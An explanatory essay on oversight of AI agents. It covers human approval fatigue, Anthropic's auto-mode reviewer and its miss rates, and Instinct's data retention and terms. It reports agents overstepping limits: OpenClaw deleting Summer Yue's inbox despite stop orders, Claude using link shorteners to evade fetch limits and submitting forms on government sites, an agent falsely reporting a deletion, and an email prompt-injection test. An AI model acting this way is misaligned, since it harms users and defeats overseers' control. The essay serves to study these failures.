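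Nobody else has confirmed this sequence of events, and some of the psychology may be the writer's interpretation. The writer also argues that the most sophisticated users will turn transparency off because they get more done without it, but one professor is weak evidence for that. Claude Code can also show diffs and ask before each edit, so the professor's settings, which are unknown, mattered more than the change of product. But sub-agents working in parallel can change code faster than anyone can read it, which gives users a practical reason to stop reading.

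### What a second model catches

By the same account, the professor still had another way of checking his results. He solved a problem in Cursor, then verified the solution in Claude and discussed the result in GPT.

Repeating a calculation, with the same model or a second one, works well against slips. A model that drops a minus sign in one attempt may get it right in the next, and a second model working from scratch is unlikely to make the same mistake. If the two answers disagree, the user knows to look for an error. Suppose a model gets 10 calculations in 100 wrong and a checker misses one error in five. One checker leaves 2 errors on average, and a second reduces that to 0.4.

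Those figures assume that the models fail independently. If they learned the same mistaken approximation from the same papers, they may all accept it. Let *e* be the number of wrong results, *s* the share of them that every model would accept, *m* the chance that a checker misses any other error, and *k* the number of checkers. The number of wrong results that survive is

*e* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ᵏ)

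If half of the 10 errors are shared, meaning every checker misses them, one checker leaves 6 errors and two leave 5.2. Adding more checkers can't reduce the total below 5. These inputs are invented, and the post mentions shared errors as a worry but doesn't measure them. But Schwartz ran into the problem when he found terms that Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed.

The professor's three checks may also have been less independent than they sound. If he had set Cursor to use Claude, then "solved in Cursor, checked in Claude" means that Claude checked its own work. Discussing a result with GPT is also a weaker test than asking GPT to derive it, because GPT sees the answer before it starts. Anthropic ran into a related problem while building a model that reviews Claude Code's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer did worse when it could also read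 the agent's messages and the results of its actions. Anthropic suspects that the way the agent presented things influenced the reviewer's decision, and now withholds both the messages and the results.

Kipping's numerical test of his integral was better evidence than a second chatbot's agreement would have been, because a check that doesn't depend on a language model avoids the errors that language models share. But checking an answer doesn't show what else the agent did while producing it. Three models can agree on the correct value of an integral even if the agent that computed it also overwrote a data file.

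### How often Claude Code users let it run

The best evidence on whether other people change their habits as the professor did comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published less than three weeks after Kipping's podcast. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and in other developers' products that use its models. To see how habits change with experience, it looked at interactive Claude Code sessions by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025.

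| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that ran with no manual approval at all | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes in the autumn to over 45 minutes in early January, so some users were letting Claude work that long without interrupting it.

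Someone who joined in September had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February. Such people are heavy users, while the figures for new users include everyone who tried Claude Code a few times and gave up. Part of the rise in automatic approval may therefore come from lighter users dropping out rather than from individual users changing their habits.

### Less care, or a different kind of care

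Anthropic proposes that the doubling comes from a change in how people supervise the agent, though the simplest explanation is that they get careless. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and the rise in interruptions shows that people are still watching.

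A user can reasonably check an agent less if it makes fewer mistakes, and there is some evidence that this happened among Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The interruptions are weaker evidence than they look, though. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In the largest group, 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users stopped it in 7 per cent of cases because they already had enough help, and in another 7 per cent because they wanted to take the next step themselves. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt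 harder tasks. The two rates come from separate comparisons, so the people who switched off approvals may not be the ones who interrupted.

Nearly all these sessions involved software, which a user can run and test before releasing it. Anthropic warns that the shift may look different in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. A user can't test a recommendation letter the way they can test software, and if they step in after the agent has sent it, they are too late.

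By August, Anthropic had better evidence. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure does not prove carelessness, since nearly all the commands were probably harmless. To find out how people respond to a harmful one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it.

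Testers refused the dangerous prompt about 17 per cent of the time when they saw it early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. A user who switches the prompts off loses a check that already failed to stop most dangerous commands.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a scientist has with his own data, because nothing of theirs was at stake. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts, so it had an interest in showing that they work badly. But the finding is consistent with older research on automation. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues. People who had an automated warning aid missed 41 per cent of the problems it failed to flag, while people without the aid missed 3 per cent. The essay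 also cites *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by agents. Over time, reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on individual lines fell by 22 per cent. Better code could explain some of that change, but not the testers' results.

Users do reject more requests when the requests are easier to judge. They rejected 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans for whole jobs, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to run a single command. Many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous. Still, a plan describes the job in terms users understand, whereas a long shell command may mean little to them even if they read it.

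The charge of carelessness is fair for individual prompts, and Anthropic's explanation is plausible for people who watch the work and know what to look for. Those people still have to notice a problem in time and be able to stop the agent.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue was director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where her job was to make AI systems do what people intend. On 23 February 2026 she wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

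Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's explanation. She had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked on her "toy inbox", a small one she used for trials. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the summarising of a conversation that has filled the context window. She said the agent then lost her original instruction. It kept the task of clearing out old mail and went ahead with it.

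A screenshot Yue posted shows the agent's commands appearing in the chat as it ran them. A comment in one command describes trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", then told it to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that she killed all its processes there.

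According to the same article, the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to restore many of them. It isn't clear how many she lost permanently.

Yue's explanation is probably right, but she did not present it as certain. When someone suggested that other instructions might have encouraged the agent to act by itself, she answered that she had already deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in its instruction files, but might have missed one.

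Either way, her order existed only as text for the model to read. With OpenClaw's default settings, nothing outside the model would enforce it once the summary left it out. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that a line in the agent's memory file would have survived compaction. The agent added such a line afterwards, promising to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. A line in that file is safer than an order in the chat, but the model can still fail to follow it.

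Read-only access would have protected Yue better. She wanted suggestions, and an agent only needs to read email to make them. Google would have refused every deletion, whatever the summary left out.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident. Testing on that inbox could not have revealed the problem, however long it went on, because the inbox was apparently too small to fill the context window. The professor's trust has the same weakness if he based it on coding projects and then extended it to his mail. A senior academic's mailbox is likely to be far larger than any test inbox.

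Her attempt to step in is also a hard case for Anthropic's idea of oversight. An expert was watching, noticed the problem and objected within a minute, yet the agent was still deleting mail at least two minutes later. Readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the word "stop". None of the four messages in the screenshot consisted of that word alone. If that is why they failed, she could have stopped the agent from her phone but did not know how. If she had been on a plane, nobody would have reached the Mac mini.

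Yue's post got nearly 10 million views, and speakers discussed it at Mobile World Congress in Barcelona the following week. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, who asked how anyone could delegate to agents safely if a safety director at Meta could not. Crawford uses the term "accountability laundering" to describe companies blaming the algorithm when something goes wrong. Yue blamed herself, and she had some reason to, but OpenClaw's makers had also chosen to let the agent run commands without asking.

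### Unintended actions by Claude on real websites

OpenClaw was a few months old when it deleted Yue's mail, but Anthropic has had comparable trouble when running Claude itself, so immature software may not fully explain the accident. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

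Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

The shortened links show how relying on rules instead of watching the agent can fail. A rule that limits which addresses one tool may fetch does little if the agent can reach the same page through another address. The rule has to apply where the connection is made, outside the agent's control.

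### Automatic review of risky actions

Anthropic's main answer to careless approval is auto mode, with its second model as reviewer. It works as follows:

1. The harness immediately allows actions that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project folder.
2. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, goes to the reviewer. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text it has read.
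3. The reviewer makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it looks again and reasons the case through.
4. If it still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer mainly looks for cases where the agent has gone beyond what the user authorised. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user typed "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked through the list, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. Astrophysicists who run simulations on shared computers often give that sort of instruction.

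Anthropic has published several error rates for the reviewer, and the experiment with paid testers allows a comparison with people.

| Who checked | What they checked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One dangerous command each, 1,053 in all | 86.4% |
| Paid testers, after 50 or more prompts | The same kind of command | About 95% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | The same 1,053 commands | 11% |
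| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped | 17% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, after improvements | Attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company | 7% |

In the direct comparison, people let through about eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. People caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. But all the commands in that comparison were clearly dangerous. The 52 real cases are closer to what a scientist would face, because the agent was trying to help and went too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

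When the reviewer missed one of these, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, a user had asked Claude to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A careful user would not make that mistake, because he would know what he had meant. Anthropic therefore says auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who really does examine every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

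Few people are that careful. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Among active users of the command-line version, 5 per cent had a standing rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent had a rule almost as broad, such as one allowing any Python program, which can also delete files or send data. For all these people, auto mode adds a check where there was little or none. Two Anthropic employees told Willison that almost everyone there uses auto mode.

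Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the job. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

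In March the reviewer blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. Its first pass alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent, and people would soon have switched it off. The second pass removed most of those false alarms, but it raised the share of real oversteps that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

Such a reviewer would have had good grounds to block the mass deletion of Yue's mail, which she had expressly forbidden, but only if her message still reached the reviewer after compaction.

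Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous or unauthorised. With a mailbox, it is often harder to judge which information the user is willing to share. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to decide what an imaginary assistant could share with other programs. They then trained a system to predict each person's choices. It was right 85.1 per cent of the time, and 94.4 per cent when it answered only if it was confident. Without a record of a person's earlier choices, it was right 66.9 per cent of the time.

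An error rate of 15 per cent would be far too high for confidential letters. Many participants also granted too much or too little access, and a system that learns from their decisions can learn those mistakes. Such a system has the advantage of prompting users less often. Agents may need many pieces of data for one request, and constant prompts tire people.

### Sandboxes, backups and logs

A sandbox that blocks every folder except one keeps the agent out of the others even if a user is tired or a reviewer makes a mistake. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because the user has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox also can't block disastrous deletions inside the permitted folder while allowing useful ones.

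A sandbox offers even less protection for email. Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini, but the mail was on Google's servers, which the agent had to reach to do its job. A sandbox that allowed the connection would have allowed the deletions too. The permissions attached to the access token limit what an agent can do to mail, as a sandbox does for files.

Backups help with mistakes that get past every other check. Auto mode relies on something similar when it allows edits in the project folder without review. Programmers usually keep such folders under version control, which stores each saved version of a file, so they can inspect a change later and reverse it. A scientist whose folder has no version control gets the automatic approval without that protection. The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent with an unrestricted shell may be able to erase both the original and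 a copy on an external disk left plugged into the laptop. By default, auto mode's reviewer is supposed to stop the agent from overwriting version history, but it misses some cases.

Yue could tell what was happening because OpenClaw posted its commands in the chat, and the screenshot shows far more than the agent's later apology does. An agent's own summary is a poor substitute for a log, which records each action the agent took. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash falsely reported that a secret had been deleted. Crawford wants companies to provide an audit that traces a failure through every step and establishes who was responsible. Such an audit requires the harness or the mail service to keep the log where the agent cannot edit it. Auto mode's default rules also cover attempts to switch logging off.

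Backups and logs help after the harm is done. With a good backup, the professor could recover a deleted folder in an afternoon. If his agent sent a confidential reference letter to the wrong people, he could look up the recipients in the log, but he could not take the letter back.

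## What the provider keeps: the Instinct assistant and the terms of service

The company behind an AI agent may keep the text the agent reads long after the job is done, and what it may do with that text depends largely on its terms of service. When someone asked the professor about those terms, he reportedly said that he did not care. In August 2026, early users of a personal assistant called Instinct learned how broad such terms can be.

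Instinct comes from Spear Street Technology, a San Francisco company. Noah Shinn, a former research scientist at the AI company Sierra, registered it in April 2026. According to Zeeb's *Official Instinct Breakdown* (2026), users text or phone the assistant, which works on its own cloud computer and stores login details for their accounts. In August it was free but invitation-only. Many users loved it. One, Sheel Mohnot, reported that it completed 15 jobs in five days, including lowering a Comcast bill. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns*, a short summary of TechCrunch's reporting, mentions this enthusiasm alongside complaints about the terms, an email Instinct sent without consent, and the emails it kept.

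### A summary from a disconnected mailbox

Claire Vo, who hosts the podcast *How I AI*, disconnected Instinct from her Google account at 11 am. At 2 pm it sent her a summary of her inbox. She confirmed that the connection was off and learned that Instinct had kept copies of her emails for later searches. Zeeb writes that she exported her data and found the full text of messages in it. At first she could not delete them.

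Accounts differ on whether Instinct could still read Vo's mailbox after she disconnected it. OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, reports that Instinct kept accessing inboxes after users revoked its permission. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* reports that Instinct used copies it had retained, with no confirmed access to Gmail after the disconnection. The last email in Instinct's records was older than the disconnection, which supports the second account, but the support is weaker because Vo didn't say whether any mail arrived in those three hours.

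The claim that the agent stored the emails in plain text comes from its own reply to Vo, according to Captain Compliance's *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox*. This is weaker evidence than the export, because a model may have little information about how its maker stores data. Even if a company encrypts its disks, the agent can receive plain text, because the system decrypts each record first.

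Peter Yang, a product designer, asked Instinct to delete his Gmail records, but it would not. The company later added a control in the settings for deleting such data. It told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the security concerns seriously, and AI Incident Database's *Instinct* notes that the company also made changes to prevent some of the agent's actions. But under its terms of 2 September, quoted in Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?*, the company "may still use the indexed Connected Service Input data" after users disconnect an account, unless they request its deletion.

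Several of these accounts come from companies that stood to benefit from bad publicity for Instinct. Norton offers a rival assistant, as does Vellum, which published Zeeb's article, and Captain Compliance sells privacy services. Still, Instinct's own terms of service confirm the main complaint.

Investors do not seem to have minded. In August, Instinct was raising $250 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. By 28 September, it had raised another $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation, as Dotson (2026) reported in *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation*.

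### Why disconnecting an account leaves the copies in place

Disconnecting a mailbox cancels the assistant's access token, so Google or Microsoft will refuse its next request for mail. Neither company can delete the mail the assistant has already copied, because those copies are in a database that belongs to the assistant's maker.

How much mail the maker keeps depends on how the assistant searches. Some assistants query the mailbox for each question and keep only what enters the conversation. Others copy messages in advance and index them, which makes searching faster but creates a second archive. Instinct built such an index. According to the help page *Auto Summarize*, the email program Superhuman also stores users' emails, using an outside vendor, if they switch on its Ask AI feature. Superhuman's AI features run on OpenAI's models. A person who uses Ask AI with Gmail may therefore have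 mail passing through Google, Superhuman, the storage vendor and OpenAI.

Someone who wants to withdraw from an arrangement like Instinct's has to think about more than the token:

- **The index.** The user has to request its deletion. For Google data, Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) also offers the option of deleting the whole account.
- **Messages from the assistant.** Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, describes getting a rundown of his important emails every morning over WhatsApp. It covered such things as bills and an insurance renewal. Deleting Instinct's index would not remove those summaries from the chat on his phone.
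- **Trained models.** If the company has already trained a model on the user's text, deleting the text does not undo the training. Instinct reserves the right to go on using models that it trained before a user opted out.

Bhatia wrote in October that users still had to request deletion manually, though he relied on earlier reports and did not test this.

A coding agent that opens files one at a time may leave less data with its provider than an assistant that indexes a mailbox. With either one, disconnecting it only prevents further reading. If the professor revokes the agent's access to a folder, the provider may still have the text of the files the agent has already read.

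### The licence and the rules on training

Testers posted screenshots of Instinct's terms on X. Users who accepted the terms gave the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store, reproduce, publish, distribute and modify their materials, and to train models on them. Zeeb adds that the company could transfer the licence to someone else or grant sub-licences.

A licence is permission to use something, so users still owned their text. But this permission never expired and users could not withdraw it. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, examined a similar clause from another company, Inflection AI, and concluded that such a licence persists even after a user deletes their account.

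To store a user's mail and work on it, a company needs some permission to copy the text, but not a permanent right to publish it. Captain Compliance argues that a perpetual licence is hard to reconcile with the deletion rights in American state privacy laws, at least if the company treats mail as training material it may keep. In practice, once the company deletes its copy, the licence covers little except copies it has passed on and models it has trained. No one in the August complaints accuses Instinct of publishing mail, so the clause matters mainly for what it would let the company, or a later owner, do.

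The privacy policy, which the company revised on 26 August, is more specific about training. By default, Instinct uses people's information to train its models. They can opt out in the settings, but only from future training, and the company may still train on anything flagged for a safety review.

The company promises not to train at all on data from Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and says it follows Google's rules for developers who use such data. If it honored that promise, it never trained on Vo's Gmail messages, even though Instinct kept copies of them. Zeeb found no equivalent exception for Microsoft data, messaging apps, screen captures, audio or location.

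The same document can therefore fall under different rules depending on how it reaches the assistant. Suppose a scientist receives a referee's report in Gmail. The company has promised not to train on the report if Instinct reads it through the Gmail connection. But the promise covers information "received directly from Google Workspace", so it may not apply if the scientist pastes the report into a chat or if Instinct captures it from his screen.

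### What users of Claude, Cursor and ChatGPT accepted

Since the professor seems to have used personal accounts, the terms for consumers would have applied to him.

Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, users keep whatever rights they have in their prompts, the text they submit to the model. Owning the text doesn't determine how long Anthropic keeps it, which employees may open it or whether the company can train a model on it. Anthropic also requires users to make sure that what they submit breaks no applicable law. If the professor's agent sends Claude a file that he had no right to share, the terms make him responsible.

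With Cursor, both Anysphere and the model's provider handle the text, so a user could not learn what Anysphere keeps by reading Anthropic's consumer terms.

ChatGPT's default rules differed greatly by account type. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, the campaign group Privacy International examined OpenAI's statements after the company launched its ChatGPT agent in 2025. The agent could search a user's mail, calendar and stored files through "connectors". The table compares Instinct's default rules with those Privacy International found for ChatGPT.

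| Account or data | Used for training by default? | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal account, at the agent's launch | Yes | Switch off "Improve the model for everyone" |
| ChatGPT, enterprise, team or student account, at the agent's launch | No | Leave the setting alone |
| Instinct, most data, August 2026 | Yes | Opt out of future training, except on data flagged for safety review |
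| Instinct, data from Google Workspace, August 2026 | No | Request deletion of stored copies |

If OpenAI's defaults were the same in January 2026 and the professor used a personal account without changing them, the company could train on mail that he connected to ChatGPT. If he used an enterprise account from the Institute, OpenAI would not have trained on his mail by default. He could change the setting quickly, but only if he knew it existed. Privacy International argues that nobody should need a guide to find the setting, and that companies should train only on the data of people who have opted in.

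ChatGPT may also keep another copy of some of the data from connected accounts if a user has switched on Memory, a feature that carries details from one conversation to the next. OpenAI lets users delete individual memories or pause the feature.

Refusing to let a provider train on text does not remove that text from its servers. As long as the company holds a copy, an employee may be able to open it, an intruder may steal it and a court may order the company to hand it over. Instinct lists complying with legal obligations among its uses of people's information. A court order for data in a professor's personal account might go straight to the provider, and the Institute's lawyers might never hear of it. A short retention period reduces all of these risks, so for someone with confidential mail it may matter more than the rule on training.

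Reading the terms once is not enough either, because Instinct may change its privacy policy and promises only "reasonable efforts" to tell users about important changes. It asks anyone who disagrees to stop using the service, but by then it may already have a copy of their mailbox.

### The case for the professor's indifference

Most people's email is already stored on a large company's servers. Gmail alone has 3 billion users, according to Fortune (2026), and in January 2026 Google gave it a feature that answers questions about the user's inbox. Google says in *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search* that it applies the same privacy and security commitments to these answers as to the rest of Gmail. Someone who has kept his email with Google for 20 years, and now lets Google's AI read it, gave up keeping it to himself long ago and might reasonably ask what he loses if Anthropic sees some of it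 too.

He can also limit the loss by opting out of training on his data where the provider allows it, using an institutional account and deleting what he no longer needs. The remaining danger would then mostly be a leak or a court order, which he already faces with his email company.

A person may also have a good reason to give up privacy. Bhatia says he values it, yet he gave Instinct his Gmail account because he was preparing for his wedding and could not keep up with important emails. He knew what worried him about the arrangement, and after a month he was still impressed. The harm early users reported was also fairly small. Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, called the email Instinct sent without asking her "innocuous". Alex Cohen, co-founder of the company Hello Patient, got Instinct to obey malicious instructions in an email, but he had sent it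 to himself as a test. Given this record, a professor could decide that saving several hours a week is worth a small chance of embarrassment.

That decision is his, but Stanton wrote that people often make this trade "without fully understanding" it. Few people read terms of service in full, and they don't need to if they have a rough idea of the worst that could happen. Vo's case shows how that idea can be wrong. Someone who assumes he can undo the access completely by disconnecting the agent will accept more risk than someone who knows that the copies remain.

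A perpetual licence is also a problem because it still binds him after his circumstances change. A scientist with nothing to hide in January may by December be ill, in a patent dispute or negotiating for another job. Cancelling the token then would not end the licence. He also cannot waive the privacy of the people who wrote to him.

### What an agent adds to an ordinary mail account

The argument that Google already has the mail overlooks the danger of a second copy. If the mail company has a probability *p* of leaking the mailbox in a given year, the agent's maker has a probability *q*, and the two are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

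*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If, for illustration, *p* is 1 per cent for a large mail company and *q* is 3 per cent for a start-up a few months old, using both raises the chance of a leak from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, and most of that risk comes from the start-up. A provider that holds only a few messages does have less to leak. But the professor can't estimate *q* from his twenty good years with Google. If he mainly wants to find things in old mail, Gmail's own AI search can do that without giving another company a copy.

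An agent also brings together scattered information. When someone links a Google account to Instinct, the company receives access to mail, calendar, files and tasks, and the user can add location, payment details and passwords for other services. A calendar entry for a visit to another university reveals little by itself, but combined with an email to its dean and a spreadsheet of local house prices, it reveals that a professor is planning to move. Google may also hold all three, but an agent is designed to connect them. An agent can learn a lot even with less access. Nield (2026) connected Claude to his Gmail and reported in *Claude genuinely saves me time when managing my inbox* that it had got to know him "scarily well".

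An agent can also act on what it reads. Anita Kirkovska, another early user, saw Instinct take a sign-up code from her email to complete a restaurant booking. Anish Acharya, an investor, reported that it reset a password by itself when a website blocked a purchase. Both got what they had asked for, but the same access could let the agent into accounts they had never meant to connect.

The company's changes after August did not stop every unwanted action. Instinct sent a reply to a public relations representative without Bhatia's final approval, while he was still working on it. He has since told it to always ask first. If that instruction exists only as text for the model to read, it has the same weakness as the one Summer Yue gave OpenClaw.

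Gmail's new feature drafts replies that the user can send, edit or ignore. Under Instinct's terms, by contrast, users appoint the assistant as their agent, with authority to make binding agreements for them. According to Norton, the law treats anything the assistant buys as the user's own purchase. If it orders the wrong thing, the user has to settle the matter with the seller, and the terms bar the user from joining a class action against Instinct.

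## Other people's data in a professor's mailbox

Much of what a senior scientist keeps in his mailbox and files concerns other people, and he has no right to waive their privacy. He received some of this material in confidence. Outsiders don't know what the professor's mailbox held, so the table lists what a scientist of his standing would typically have.

| Material | Whom it could hurt if it spread |
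|---|---|
| Referee reports and submitted manuscripts | The authors, whose results are unpublished, and the referee, who is usually anonymous |
| Reviews of grants and telescope time | The applicants, whose ideas a rival could use, and the members of the panel |
| Recommendation letters | The candidate, and the writer, who expected only a few readers |
| Job and admission applications | The applicants and the people who wrote letters for them |
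| Students' records | Students whose grades, illnesses or misconduct appear in them |
| Drafts and data from colleagues | Colleagues who could lose credit for a discovery |

An agent that reads such a document may pass it on to a stranger, as Ash did in *Agents of Chaos*, but funders' rules mostly cover the copy sent to the provider.

### The NIH's ban on AI in grant review

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, asks outside scientists to judge its grant applications. On 23 June 2023 it barred them from using language models or other generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. Under NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), reviewers also break the confidentiality rules by "uploading or sharing content or original concepts" from an application or critique to online generative AI tools.

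NIH's main reason for the ban is that AI tools offer "no guarantee of where data are being sent, saved, viewed, or used". Before taking part in a review meeting, reviewers must certify that they understand the ban and will follow it. NIH may make an exception for technology that a reviewer needs because of a disability, but the reviewer must tell the official in charge before using it.

University of New England's *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality*, a repost of NIH's explanation, includes the invented case of Dr Smith, a reviewer tired from reading too many applications. Smith pastes the main sections into a public chatbot to get a first draft of each critique, planning to edit it before submitting it. NIH does not allow this, even though it saves hours. NIH also says it picks reviewers for their individual judgement, which a model trained on published opinion would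 make more uniform.

The ban is still in force, and NIH (2026) repeated it in May in a set of reminders about AI. Applicants may use AI for limited help with their own proposals, but NIH won't consider an application that AI has substantially written. The looser rule for applicants makes sense as far as confidentiality goes, because an applicant who gives a chatbot his proposal is risking his own idea rather than someone else's.

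### An agent that nobody asked to review anything

Dr Smith chose to upload the applications. A reviewer with a mailbox agent could share one unintentionally. Suppose he asks the agent to find a hotel booking, and the search also returns a message with a draft critique attached. The agent opens it to check whether it is relevant, and the text goes to the provider.

NIH wrote its notice when people mostly pasted text into chatbots, and the notice does not mention agents with standing access to a mailbox. The table is an interpretation of how the notice's wording applies to several situations, not an NIH ruling.

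| What happens | Ban on using AI for critiques | Ban on sharing content with online AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer asks the agent to draft a critique | Broken | Broken |
| The agent opens an application while looking for something else | Not broken | Probably broken |
| An assistant copies the whole mailbox, including a critique, into its index | Not broken | Probably broken |
| The agent could open the material but never does | Not broken | Probably not broken |
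| A model running entirely on the reviewer's laptop drafts a critique | Broken | Probably not broken |

The reviewer would have a weak defence if he said that he uploaded nothing and that the agent picked the message by itself, because he gave it access to a mailbox that he knew, or should have known, contained confidential material. NIH also explains that the older ban on sharing applications with undesignated people covers websites, apps and AI platforms.

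The professor has a better objection if his university's mail is already on Google's or Microsoft's servers. In that case, the grant application reached an outside company before any agent read it, and NIH plainly does not expect reviewers to give up email. But a university normally has a contract with its mail company, while he seems to have been using agents on personal accounts. NIH has also singled out generative AI tools, so a reviewer can't assume that what is acceptable for a mail server is acceptable for an agent.

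The reviewer's computer may be a bigger problem than his mail. NIH gives reviewers access to applications through a secure website, and a reviewer who downloads them has copies on his disk. An agent with an unrestricted shell can open those copies. If it also controls a browser in which he is logged in, it may be able to enter the review system. NIH (2021) told reviewers not to share their passwords for that system with anyone and to keep review materials in secure locations at all times. Its current rules also forbid reviewers to give system access to anyone without an official role in the review.

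Under NIH's confidentiality rules, the agency can respond to a breach by notifying the reviewer's institution, ending his service or seeking to bar him from federal funding. Reviewers sign the confidentiality certification under penalty of perjury, and a false statement to the government can bring up to five years in prison. The false-statement law applies only to people who lie "knowingly and willfully", so it would not cover a reviewer who had forgotten what his agent could open, though NIH could still remove him from the panel.

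The applicant also has no way to see that an agent read the proposal, and the reviewer may not know either unless he checks the log. Compliance therefore depends on where he keeps the material. Because Google's read permission covers a whole mailbox, a reviewer who wants an agent for his ordinary mail would need to keep reviews in a separate account and downloaded files somewhere the agent can't reach.

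### Rules closer to astronomy

An astrophysicist is unlikely to review for NIH, but the bodies that fund astronomy and run its telescopes have similar rules. The National Science Foundation (NSF) adopted one on 14 December 2023. Its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) bars reviewers from uploading any content from proposals or reviews to AI tools that the agency has not approved. Taylor (2023) reported in *NSF Restricts Use of AI in Grant Proposal Reviews* that NSF had not yet approved any. Reviewers may give AI tools information that is already public.

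NSF treats anything uploaded to a tool outside its own firewall as entering the public domain. This is an exaggeration if taken literally, since a document doesn't become public just because a provider has a copy. But it means that NSF considers a reviewer's upload a breach even if the provider, under its terms of service, deletes the text after a month and never trains on it.

NSF has since changed its definition of research misconduct as well. According to Old Dominion University's *NSF has Updated it Research Misconduct guidelines on using AI*, the new definition applies to awards from 8 December 2025 and includes fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed through AI tools, including when reviewing proposals. A reviewer could be held responsible if their agent invents a reference in a critique. The change does not cover leaks, which fall under the confidentiality rule.

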